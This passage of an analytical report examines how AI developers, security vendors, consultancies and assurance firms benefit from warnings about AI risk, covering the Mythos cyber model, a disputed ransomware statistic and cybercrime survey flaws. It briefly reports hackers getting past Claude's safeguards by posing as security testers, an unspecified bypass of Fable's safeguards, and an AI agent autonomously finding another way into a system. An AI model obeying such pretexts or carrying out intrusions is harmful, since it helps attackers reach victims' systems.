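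The partners' research gave some support to the fear that GPT-2 could be misused, for instance by propagandists. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. That August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, trained using roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google.

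OpenAI had a conflict of interest in reporting on its own warning, but the result did not support the warning. The delay may explain this result by having kept the model away from propagandists, or they may have had little use for software that needed several attempts to produce a good paragraph. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, which favours the second explanation.

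OpenAI overstated the danger of GPT-2, though with more hedging than people remember. It was more accurate about where the technology was going. Machine-written spam, phishing and fake articles became common a few years later, when people had much better models.

### The Mythos announcement

The public first heard of Mythos by accident, through the data leak in March 2026 that sent security shares down. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that other AI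 developers, perhaps including less careful ones, would soon have models this good, and that the damage to economies and public safety could be severe.

This warning concerns catastrophic risk and does not mention extinction. It was also easier to check than OpenAI's. The maintainers of OpenBSD could confirm whether the flaw was real, and Anthropic said that they and others had already repaired the examples it described. For many flaws that nobody had yet repaired, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. After the repair, Anthropic could release the document, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the company had not changed its claim.

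Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and safety. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that the company had never published one for a model it was not selling.

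The announcement drew attention far beyond the software industry. Thomas Friedman, who had been writing about the war with Iran, devoted his New York Times column to it instead. According to Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the column alarmed millions of readers. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks consulted the authorities and security experts about the risk. Advertising could not have prompted those consultations, but a bank that fears Mythos may decide to buy its defences from another company.

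### Free credits and a price list

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organisation. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because the company paid only for the computing. It also gave $4 million in cash to groups that maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

When the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.) These prices were five times what Anthropic charged in June for Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Project Glasswing may have had other purposes, but a free trial followed by a high price is an ordinary way to sell software.

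Customers also had a reason to keep buying. Drew Breunig, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), noticed that the British government's testers got better results from Mythos the more tokens they used. If this continues, Breunig said, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. The testers allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at their hardest exercises. At Anthropic's prices, using them all costs between $2,500, if every token is input, and $12,500, if every token is output. Anthropic had told defenders to hurry, and it would earn money from their spending.

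How much Anthropic gave up is harder to estimate. Holding back its best model for two months while revenue was growing very fast looks expensive. But if Anthropic lacked the chips to run a large model for everyone, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to. Planet Earth and Beyond's blog post *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* cited an OpenAI memo that described Anthropic as short of computing power, though that memo came from a competitor and also needs checking. The post also pointed out that the announcement followed weeks of complaints about Claude's coding tool and a leak of the tool's source code, and that Anthropic was planning to list its shares.

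Sam Altman's version of the commercial charge is the best known. On the *Core Memory* podcast, he called the restricted release "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then says, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Business Today, *Inside Claude Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic was giving away $100 million, not charging it, though it had also set prices for afterwards.

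Altman sells a competing product, and his company soon had a restricted security model too. On 7 May OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. A source told Axios that its abilities were roughly on a par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only the version with fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic had not offered the public any model from the Mythos family. Still, OpenAI had evidently concluded that some versions of such a model should go only to people it trusted.

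### Doubts in the security field

Many security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Gary McGraw, who has worked on security for decades, told The Star (*Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?*, 2026) that the technology was not too dangerous to release and that hoarding it would not solve the real problem. Defenders need such tools as much as attackers do, and keeping one from the public also keeps it from thousands of small companies that are not Anthropic partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, but most of their smaller competitors were not.

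Other critics complained that they could not check Anthropic's claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped", because Anthropic had not made clear how much human researchers had helped or under what conditions the model found the flaws. According to the Planet Earth and Beyond post, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the language vague and the figures insufficient to verify the claims. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who had recently left Meta to start his own AI company, reportedly dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", which, unlike Altman's criticism, suggests that Anthropic believed its own warning.

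The Spectator Australia argued persuasively that the claims were not empty, because Anthropic was giving the model to its biggest rivals, who would have said so if it did not work. Google and Microsoft both develop AI and had the model from the start. They also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Google owns part of the company, so they had some reason to judge the model kindly. But the partners' engineers would have known within days if the model could do nothing special, and they probably would not all have kept quiet.

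The sceptics' best technical evidence came from AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools. AISLE found that small models, free for anyone to download, could also recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. However, its researchers had given those models the relevant stretch of code, and recognising a flaw there is much easier than finding it in millions of lines.

### What outside testers found

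On 13 April, the British government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports results from two kinds of test. One kind was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025.

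The institute also built simulated company networks, in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed every attempt on "Cooling Tower", a network that simulates industrial equipment.

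With only ten attempts, the true success rate on "The Last Ones" could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones because they had no defenders watching, lacked security tools that companies often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

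A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April. If so, the institute's April figures understated what Anthropic had announced, and Mythos had not improved since its launch, as Shah's headline might suggest.

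The institute had also been raising its estimate of how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks. It measures the tasks that models can complete by how long a human would need to do them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted.

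#### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The fullest outside review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them to break in.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of models' ability to exploit flaws into one index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, though the true figure could be between three and 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to test results from the earlier version of Mythos and partly to tests so easy that both models got close to full marks. The index relies on some results that developers published themselves, including results from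 a test that Anthropic designed, but the British institute's simulations support the same conclusion.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. In April, 21 well-known organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in their software than the 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But they also began spending much more on the search, helped by credits from Anthropic. If a company found 10 flaws a month with an older model and 30 with Mythos after tripling the amount of code it scanned, Mythos would be no better at finding flaws than the older model.

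Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a tougher test because its volunteer maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against the danger these models pose, said the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

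Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding software flaws, and that the new model's advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. It rejected the idea that the warning was mere hype, arguing that if anyone could use such a model freely, companies would have to fix their software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

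### From 50 organisations to the public

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week earlier. The company said it now trusted its safeguards, which blocked risky requests about biology and cybersecurity and in most cases passed them to Opus 4.8. The price was $10 and $50 per million tokens. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, a more capable successor to Mythos Preview.

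The timing fits the cynical reading that the warning lasted just long enough to build demand for the product. It also fits what Anthropic wrote in April, that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone but needed better safeguards first. The stronger evidence in the company's favor is that it kept the most dangerous abilities restricted, so ordinary customers still could not buy them.

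Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Officials gave no details in their letter, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone had used the method to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and that rival models on sale could find them too.

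Anthropic was now making the same argument its critics had made in April, that other models could do these things. This did not quite contradict its earlier warning, which was about Mythos without safeguards, while its defence was about Fable with them. But Anthropic had spent two months persuading governments that such models were a matter of national security, and it had little control over what officials did with the idea. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public had no access for 18 days. Anthropic first had to agree to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Its new safeguards also made the product worse by blocking harmless coding requests more often.

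OpenAI was affected too. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 approved organisations. If Anthropic had hoped that fear of Mythos would bring rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, that did not happen in June, because Anthropic lost a model it was already selling and OpenAI only had to delay one.

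Restricted access has since become an ordinary part of Anthropic's business. In October it expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Altman could fairly call this an ongoing business of selling bomb shelters, but OpenAI has one too. If a company's model really can break into networks, the company has few other responsible ways to sell it to the people who defend them.

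#### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

A month after the announcement, Reuters found security practitioners who thought governments had overreacted, according to Yellow's *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, put the odds that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

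Later events support some of Anthropic's claims. It had predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. The summer's unintended break-ins, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, mostly involved other models, so they support the general warning more than the claims about Mythos Preview. The predicted severe damage to economies and public safety had not happened by the end of November, but nobody can tell how much the repairs made by Glasswing's members helped to prevent it.

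The GPT-2 warning brought OpenAI publicity and was mostly wrong about GPT-2. The Mythos warning brought Anthropic far more publicity, along with paying customers, and was largely right about the model's ability to exploit flaws. Someone who judged the two announcements only by what the companies stood to gain would have wrongly trusted OpenAI more, since it had nothing to sell. The British institute's simulations and Epoch AI's review were much better guides, because the testers could measure what the model did regardless of Anthropic's motives.

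They could do so only because Anthropic gave the institute access, which the company can withdraw. In September Anthropic released an updated Fable to the public and kept its stronger counterpart, Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners. The institute reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 beforehand. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

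## Threat figures published by security companies

The British institute could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos by running the model, but nobody can rerun last year's cyberattacks. So anyone who wants to know how many of them involved AI usually has to ask the companies that sell protection against them. Those companies see many attacks, but they also earn more when customers are worried.

### The 80% ransomware paper

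Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (April 2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Siegel and Zeijlemaker worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre in MIT's business school, and their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software for measuring cyber risk. By September the trade press was repeating the figure. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical" and rested on comprehensive real-world data.

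The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware gangs "AI-enabled" and counted all of those gangs' attacks in 2024. They did not describe examining any of the attacks for signs of AI. By that method, a gang that had once used a chatbot to edit an email would have all its attacks counted as AI attacks. The paper's subtitle called the attacks "AI-Driven", a stronger term than "AI-enabled".

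The total of 2,811 is stranger. Later in the paper, Siegel and colleagues list yearly attack counts for ten gangs that they call "AI associated", and the ten counts for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited beside the gang's name in the list of eight |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
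| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by a security company |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's research on the gang's use of AI |
| Play | 340 | Not in the list |
| Medusa | 199 | Not in the list |

The 80.83% figure appears to be the share of attacks by ten chosen gangs that eight of those gangs carried out, leaving out every other gang. Siegel and colleagues also gave 2,811 as the total number of attacks for 2023 and 2024 combined, which can't be right, because their own table lists 5,562 attacks by the ten gangs over those two years. The table also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although the gang started in February 2024, according to the government advisory they cite for it.

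Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the government advisories mentions AI. The four gangs listed with advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 supposed AI attacks, or 75%. The evidence is strongest for FunkSec, because the security company Check Point had found signs that the gang used AI to help write its malware. FunkSec made 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. Siegel and colleagues also cited a Microsoft report and a public list of hackers who use AI, but they did not explain what each gang had done to qualify.

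#### What the critics said

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in late October. He objected that it offered no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper gave REvil as an example of a gang that used AI to set its ransom demands, but REvil was active before the boom in generative AI. Beaumont said the cited sources contained no such claim. The paper also presented WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive programs from 2017, as AI-powered. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology.

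Beaumont also said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. This is weaker evidence than his criticism of the paper, because investigators who find malware can't always tell whether a chatbot helped write it. The same uncertainty means there was no basis for a figure with two decimal places.

#### Safe Security's part in it

The title page listed all four authors' employers, including Safe Security, but the paper had no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Its closing advice recommended "automated AI driven risk quantification", which Safe Security sells, and cited a post on the company's own blog in support.

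Gooding pointed out that the MIT centre is a consortium whose corporate members pay to collaborate on research. She did not think this unethical, but worried that readers would take MIT's name as a sign of independent review. Safe Security also had a place on the "AI for Cybersecurity" panel that Siegel moderated at the centre's conference, according to a meeting summary from MIT CAMS. None of this shows that the company asked for a high number. (Gooding works for Socket, which also sells security software.)

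MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". It also rewrote its article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note explaining that references to the paper were removed. In May 2026, the editor's note still described the paper as being updated.

According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were these: ransomware gangs were using AI more, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies could prepare now. The first and third points may well be true. The second is an odd defence of the paper, which claimed to have already measured that use.

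### How one person can add $5 billion

Siegel and colleagues counted incidents, but many other figures come from surveys, in which researchers ask people what they lost to cybercrime and scale up the answers to a whole country. Florêncio and Herley concluded in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that no faith whatever could be placed in the surveys they examined. Both worked for Microsoft, which sells security products, so they had no obvious commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

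Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so each dollar of reported losses adds $200,000 to the national estimate. If 20 people truthfully report losing $250 each, their losses total $5,000 and the national estimate is $1 billion. If one more person falsely reports losing $25,000, the estimate rises by $5 billion, to six times what it should be.

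Underreporting cannot cancel out invented losses, because nobody can report losing less than nothing. If all 20 real victims forgot their losses, the estimate would fall by only $1 billion. A bigger survey doesn't help much either. If one person in 1,000 invents a $25,000 loss, a survey of 100,000 people will include about 100 such people, and its estimate will still be $5 billion too high.

The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006 and threw out two people's answers, one because what they described was not identity theft and the other because it did not match the record. Florêncio and Herley report that keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of total losses, roughly tripling it. The commission's estimate fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Unless losses really fell and rose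 that much, the surveys could not measure them.

Surveys can be inaccurate even if everyone tells the truth. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of them. Victims may also be more likely to respond, and if they are five times as likely as other people, the survey will show about five times too many victims.

A survey about attacks that used AI would have a further difficulty, because victims seldom know whether AI was used. A company can see that criminals have locked its files, but not whether a chatbot wrote the email that let them in. Florêncio and Herley noticed a similar fault in surveys that asked victims how much the thief had gained, which victims could only guess.

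Opinion surveys are less vulnerable to false answers, since one among 1,100 moves a percentage by less than a tenth of a point, but they measure opinions rather than attacks. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against ransomware, sponsored a survey of 1,100 security leaders in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Gooding noted that the survey gave no evidence of such attacks. A vendor that warns its customers about AI ransomware and then asks them what they worry about may partly be measuring the effect of its own marketing.

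### What counts as a cost

In February 2011 Detica, a security business owned by the defence company BAE, estimated in a report for the Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost the United Kingdom £27 billion a year. About £21 billion of that fell on companies, mostly through stolen secrets and espionage. Experts and journalists widely disbelieved the estimate, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics for defensible figures.

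Their answer was Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which appeared in 2012. They separated three costs that a single headline figure can hide:

- Direct losses are what victims lose, such as money taken from a bank account and the time spent recovering it.
- Indirect losses fall on society more widely. If people stop trusting online banking, for example, banks have to keep more branches open.
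- Defence costs are what people spend on prevention, including antivirus software, spam filters and the police.

Defence costs are income for security companies. If a vendor includes them in "the cost of cybercrime", every sale makes the problem look bigger, and the vendor can use the larger figure to sell more.

The best-known example in the paper is spam. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners roughly $2.7 million. Spam prevention probably cost the world more than $1 billion that year, or at least 370 times as much. Without filters there would have been far more spam, but Anderson and colleagues thought it would have been cheaper to arrest the people responsible. They recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. Seven years later, the follow-up study, *Measuring the Changing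 Cost of Cybercrime*, reached broadly the same conclusion.

Anderson and colleagues described how security vendors' figures can push policy towards what the vendors sell. Published statistics exaggerated the number of phishing websites and separate attackers, so some police forces decided the problem was too scattered for them to tackle. This left the public to buy protection, although a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

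Police and intelligence agencies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want funding and powers that override privacy. Levi, one of the co-authors, wrote that people had come to believe they needed very high figures to win both. Figures can also be too low, because some fraud goes unnoticed or unreported. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported card losses had fallen partly because banks were pushing the cost onto shops and cardholders.

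These studies came out before criminals had capable AI models. They are good evidence of how people exaggerate threats, but a hospital can't use them to decide how much to spend on security in 2026.

### Anthropic's espionage report

AI developers can see what people type into their models, which security companies can't. They also sell those models to defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They got round Claude's safeguards by telling it that it worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic said that AI had done 80–90% of the work, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

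Beaumont and other researchers complained that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations could use to look for the same hackers. Without them, nobody outside could confirm that the attacks had happened as described. Anthropic had written that it notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities, which helps the victims but does not let the public check the account. Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

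The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If Claude ran 900 commands and a person ran 100, AI did 90% of the work by that count. But if the person also chose the target, approved the break-in and decided what to steal, most people would say the person ran the operation.

Anthropic's interests could have led it to overstate or understate the attack. Its report made Claude look powerful and advised security teams to try using AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. But Anthropic also told customers that spies had tricked Claude, and that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Later tests by the AI Security Institute make the story more believable, since Opus 4.6, a newer model than any the hackers could have used, got on average halfway through a simulated break-in without help. A weaker model with a person correcting it could plausibly have done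 much of what Anthropic described.

### A webinar about Mythos

Sellers can profit from a warning without citing a statistic. The trade publication SC Media scheduled an online event, *Why Mythos is the cybersecurity crisis we need* (2026), for 22 July 2026. Tanium, which sells software for managing and protecting a company's computers, sponsored the event. One of the three speakers was the Tanium vice-president in charge of its products for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The others were an analyst from the market research firm IDC and an independent researcher.

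The announcement said the industry was panicking about Mythos and should see an opportunity. It promised to explain how security staff could use Mythos "to justify long-postponed security upgrades" and described automated tools for finding and repairing flaws as "must-haves". People had to give their employer and job title to register and could tick a box to hear about more events.

The advice may have been good. Many companies put off upgrades for years, and Epoch AI had also concluded that models like Mythos would force them to repair software faster. But the organisers addressed people who already wanted the upgrades and needed an argument to persuade whoever controlled the budget. Salesmen usually use fear, uncertainty and doubt on customers, but here the sponsor was helping the customer's own staff use the same tactic on their bosses.

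### When the sellers were right

Security companies and AI developers often see a new kind of attack before governments do, because they run the software under attack or the model the attacker is using. In May 2023 the antivirus company McAfee warned that criminals were cloning voices to commit fraud. Gooding reported that by 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was describing voice cloning, deepfakes and AI-written phishing emails as real criminal methods. ENISA thus confirmed the kinds of attack that sellers had named, but it did not confirm their figures, including the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware.

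Sellers can also be careful about what they have found, even when a more alarming finding would help their sales. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to several governments had used OpenAI's models, but that they had not seen significant attacks that relied on the models.

In 2025 the security company ESET found a program that used an OpenAI model to search a victim's files and write ransom notes, and named it PromptLock. ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. It was wrong, because the program came from a New York University research project, though ESET's researchers had told CyberScoop that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept.

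The critics' view of 2025 may already be out of date. SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race* describes an extortion campaign called JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent failed to log in to a system, worked out why and got in another way 31 seconds later, without human help. This is not strong evidence, since it comes from a software company's own blog, but investigators can confirm or refute a claim about one attack much more easily than a percentage.

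### Checking a threat figure

Readers can learn a lot about a threat figure without any technical knowledge:

- **Sample.** The number of victims matters more than the number of people surveyed. Florêncio and Herley describe a survey of 4,000 people that contained only about three victims of phishing. A security company's customers may not be typical either, since some of them bought protection because criminals had already attacked them.
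- **Definition.** A useful report explains what an attacker must do with AI for the attack to count. Translating a ransom note with a chatbot is very different from letting an agent choose the victim and break in.
- **Denominator.** A percentage needs a clear total or starting point. SlashNext, which sold email security, announced in 2023 that phishing emails had risen 1,265% since ChatGPT's launch. Siegel and colleagues cited this for a rise of over 1,000% in AI-generated phishing emails, but SlashNext's headline was about phishing emails in general. For losses, a report should give the median (the middle answer) as well as the average. In the example with the false $25,000 claim, the median loss is still $250 but the average has jumped to about $1,430. Florêncio and Herley warn that when the average is more than about four times the median, only an impractically large survey would be reliable.
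- **Funding.** The sponsor's name is often at the bottom of the page, and the recommendations may show what the sponsor sells. A sponsored figure can still be right, as Check Point's work on FunkSec suggests, but a buyer should look for a second estimate from someone who does not sell the remedy.

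## What consultancies, auditors, evaluators and insurers earn from AI risk

Like security vendors, consultancies, auditors, evaluators and insurers sell protection against AI risk. Financial accounts, official surveys and contracts show roughly what they earn, and very little of that money depends on fear of human extinction.

### Consultancies

Management consultancies earn far more by helping clients adopt AI than by warning them about it. BCG (2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, with more than 40%, or over $5.7 billion, from AI and technology services. A senior partner at McKinsey put AI-driven work at about 40% of the firm's business, according to Storyboard18's *McKinsey embraces AI at scale* (2026). Bain estimates its share from technology and AI at about 30%, according to Lider's *Konzultantske kuće pod pritiskom AI-ja mijenjaju model naplate*. Each firm decides for itself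 what counts as AI work, so the percentages are hard to compare, and none of them shows how much clients paid for advice on risk.

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sell advice on writing AI policies, keeping records of the models clients use and preparing for laws such as the EU's AI Act. Their annual accounts have no separate line for this work, but Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture*, gives a partial clue. The four firms' UK revenue grew by only about 2% over the last financial year. General consulting shrank, and the growth came from mandatory regulatory work and from advice on AI and other technology. Clients have to buy mandatory work whether or not they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, so the Big Four could profit from other people's warnings if those warnings led to new laws.

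Neither EY's survey of 975 senior executives, published in October 2025, nor BCG's announcement of its results dwells on catastrophe, which suggests that consultants don't make their money by frightening clients with it. The most common problems in EY's survey were breaches of AI regulations, harm to sustainability goals and biased output. Some 99% of the executives said AI risks had cost their companies money, a share so high that the survey probably defined loss very broadly. EY, which sells help with AI governance, also found that companies with better AI governance did better in business. BCG's announcement mentions risk only to advertise that BCG uses AI responsibly and holds an international certificate for managing it.

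This emphasis makes commercial sense, because a consultant can sell a client a policy on personal data or a review of its contracts.

Consultants also run into ordinary AI risks in their own work. In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, for a fee of about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

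#### AI as a threat to consultants

On 18 June 2026 Accenture's shares fell by a record 20% on fears that AI would disrupt consulting, Dina (2026) reported in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*. By the following week they had lost more than 57% in twelve months, according to Holloway's (2026) *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%*. The fear is understandable because clients have traditionally paid for junior consultants' hours, and Lider reports that McKinsey consultants who use the firm's AI assistant spend 30% less time on analysis. Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears* reports that strong results on 1 October lifted the shares 15.8% in a day, but this recovered only part of the loss.

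Talk of all-powerful AI may therefore bring a consultancy clients, but it also gives shareholders reason to think those clients may soon not need consultants. On the day of the June fall, Accenture agreed to spend $4.18 billion on three cybersecurity companies, which suggests it expects demand for cybersecurity to last.

### The British market for checking AI

AI assurance is the business of checking whether an AI system works as it should and giving customers or regulators evidence of the result. Britain has one of the fullest official counts. In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms sold assurance goods and services, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and BCS, the professional body for computing, estimates that these generated about £360 million. The other £650 million came from firms that do assurance alongside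 other work, so the total depends heavily on how much of those firms' business analysts counted as assurance.

The £1.01 billion is gross value added, which is sales minus the cost of the goods and services a firm buys. ICAEW (2025), the accountants' professional body, called it revenue, which would normally be larger. Employment is easier to compare across industries. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), British cybersecurity firms employ 69,600 people, more than five times as many.

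British officials support assurance largely because they want companies to use more AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way to give firms the confidence to invest. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) likewise argue in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that a thriving assurance industry could speed up adoption. Assurance firms need customers who worry enough to pay for a check but still want to buy the system, so people who think AI should not be built at all are unlikely to buy from them.

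#### How a market forecast gets large

The government first forecast that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The figure came from *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a report the ministry commissioned from the economics consultancy Frontier Economics. It assumed that the market would keep growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers to growth remained. The government's roadmap of September 2025 raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion if Britain dealt with the barriers. Both forecasts started from £1.01 billion, so the extra £12 billion came from changed assumptions, not a new count of firms.

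The table shows the yearly growth rates needed to get from £1.01 billion in 2024 to each of the two forecasts. The first row shows the result of growing at half the rate needed to reach the earlier forecast.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Size in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows to half the recent rate | 9% | £2.7 billion |
| Recent growth continues | 18.5% | £6.53 billion |
| Growth speeds up as barriers fall | 30.5% | £18.8 billion |

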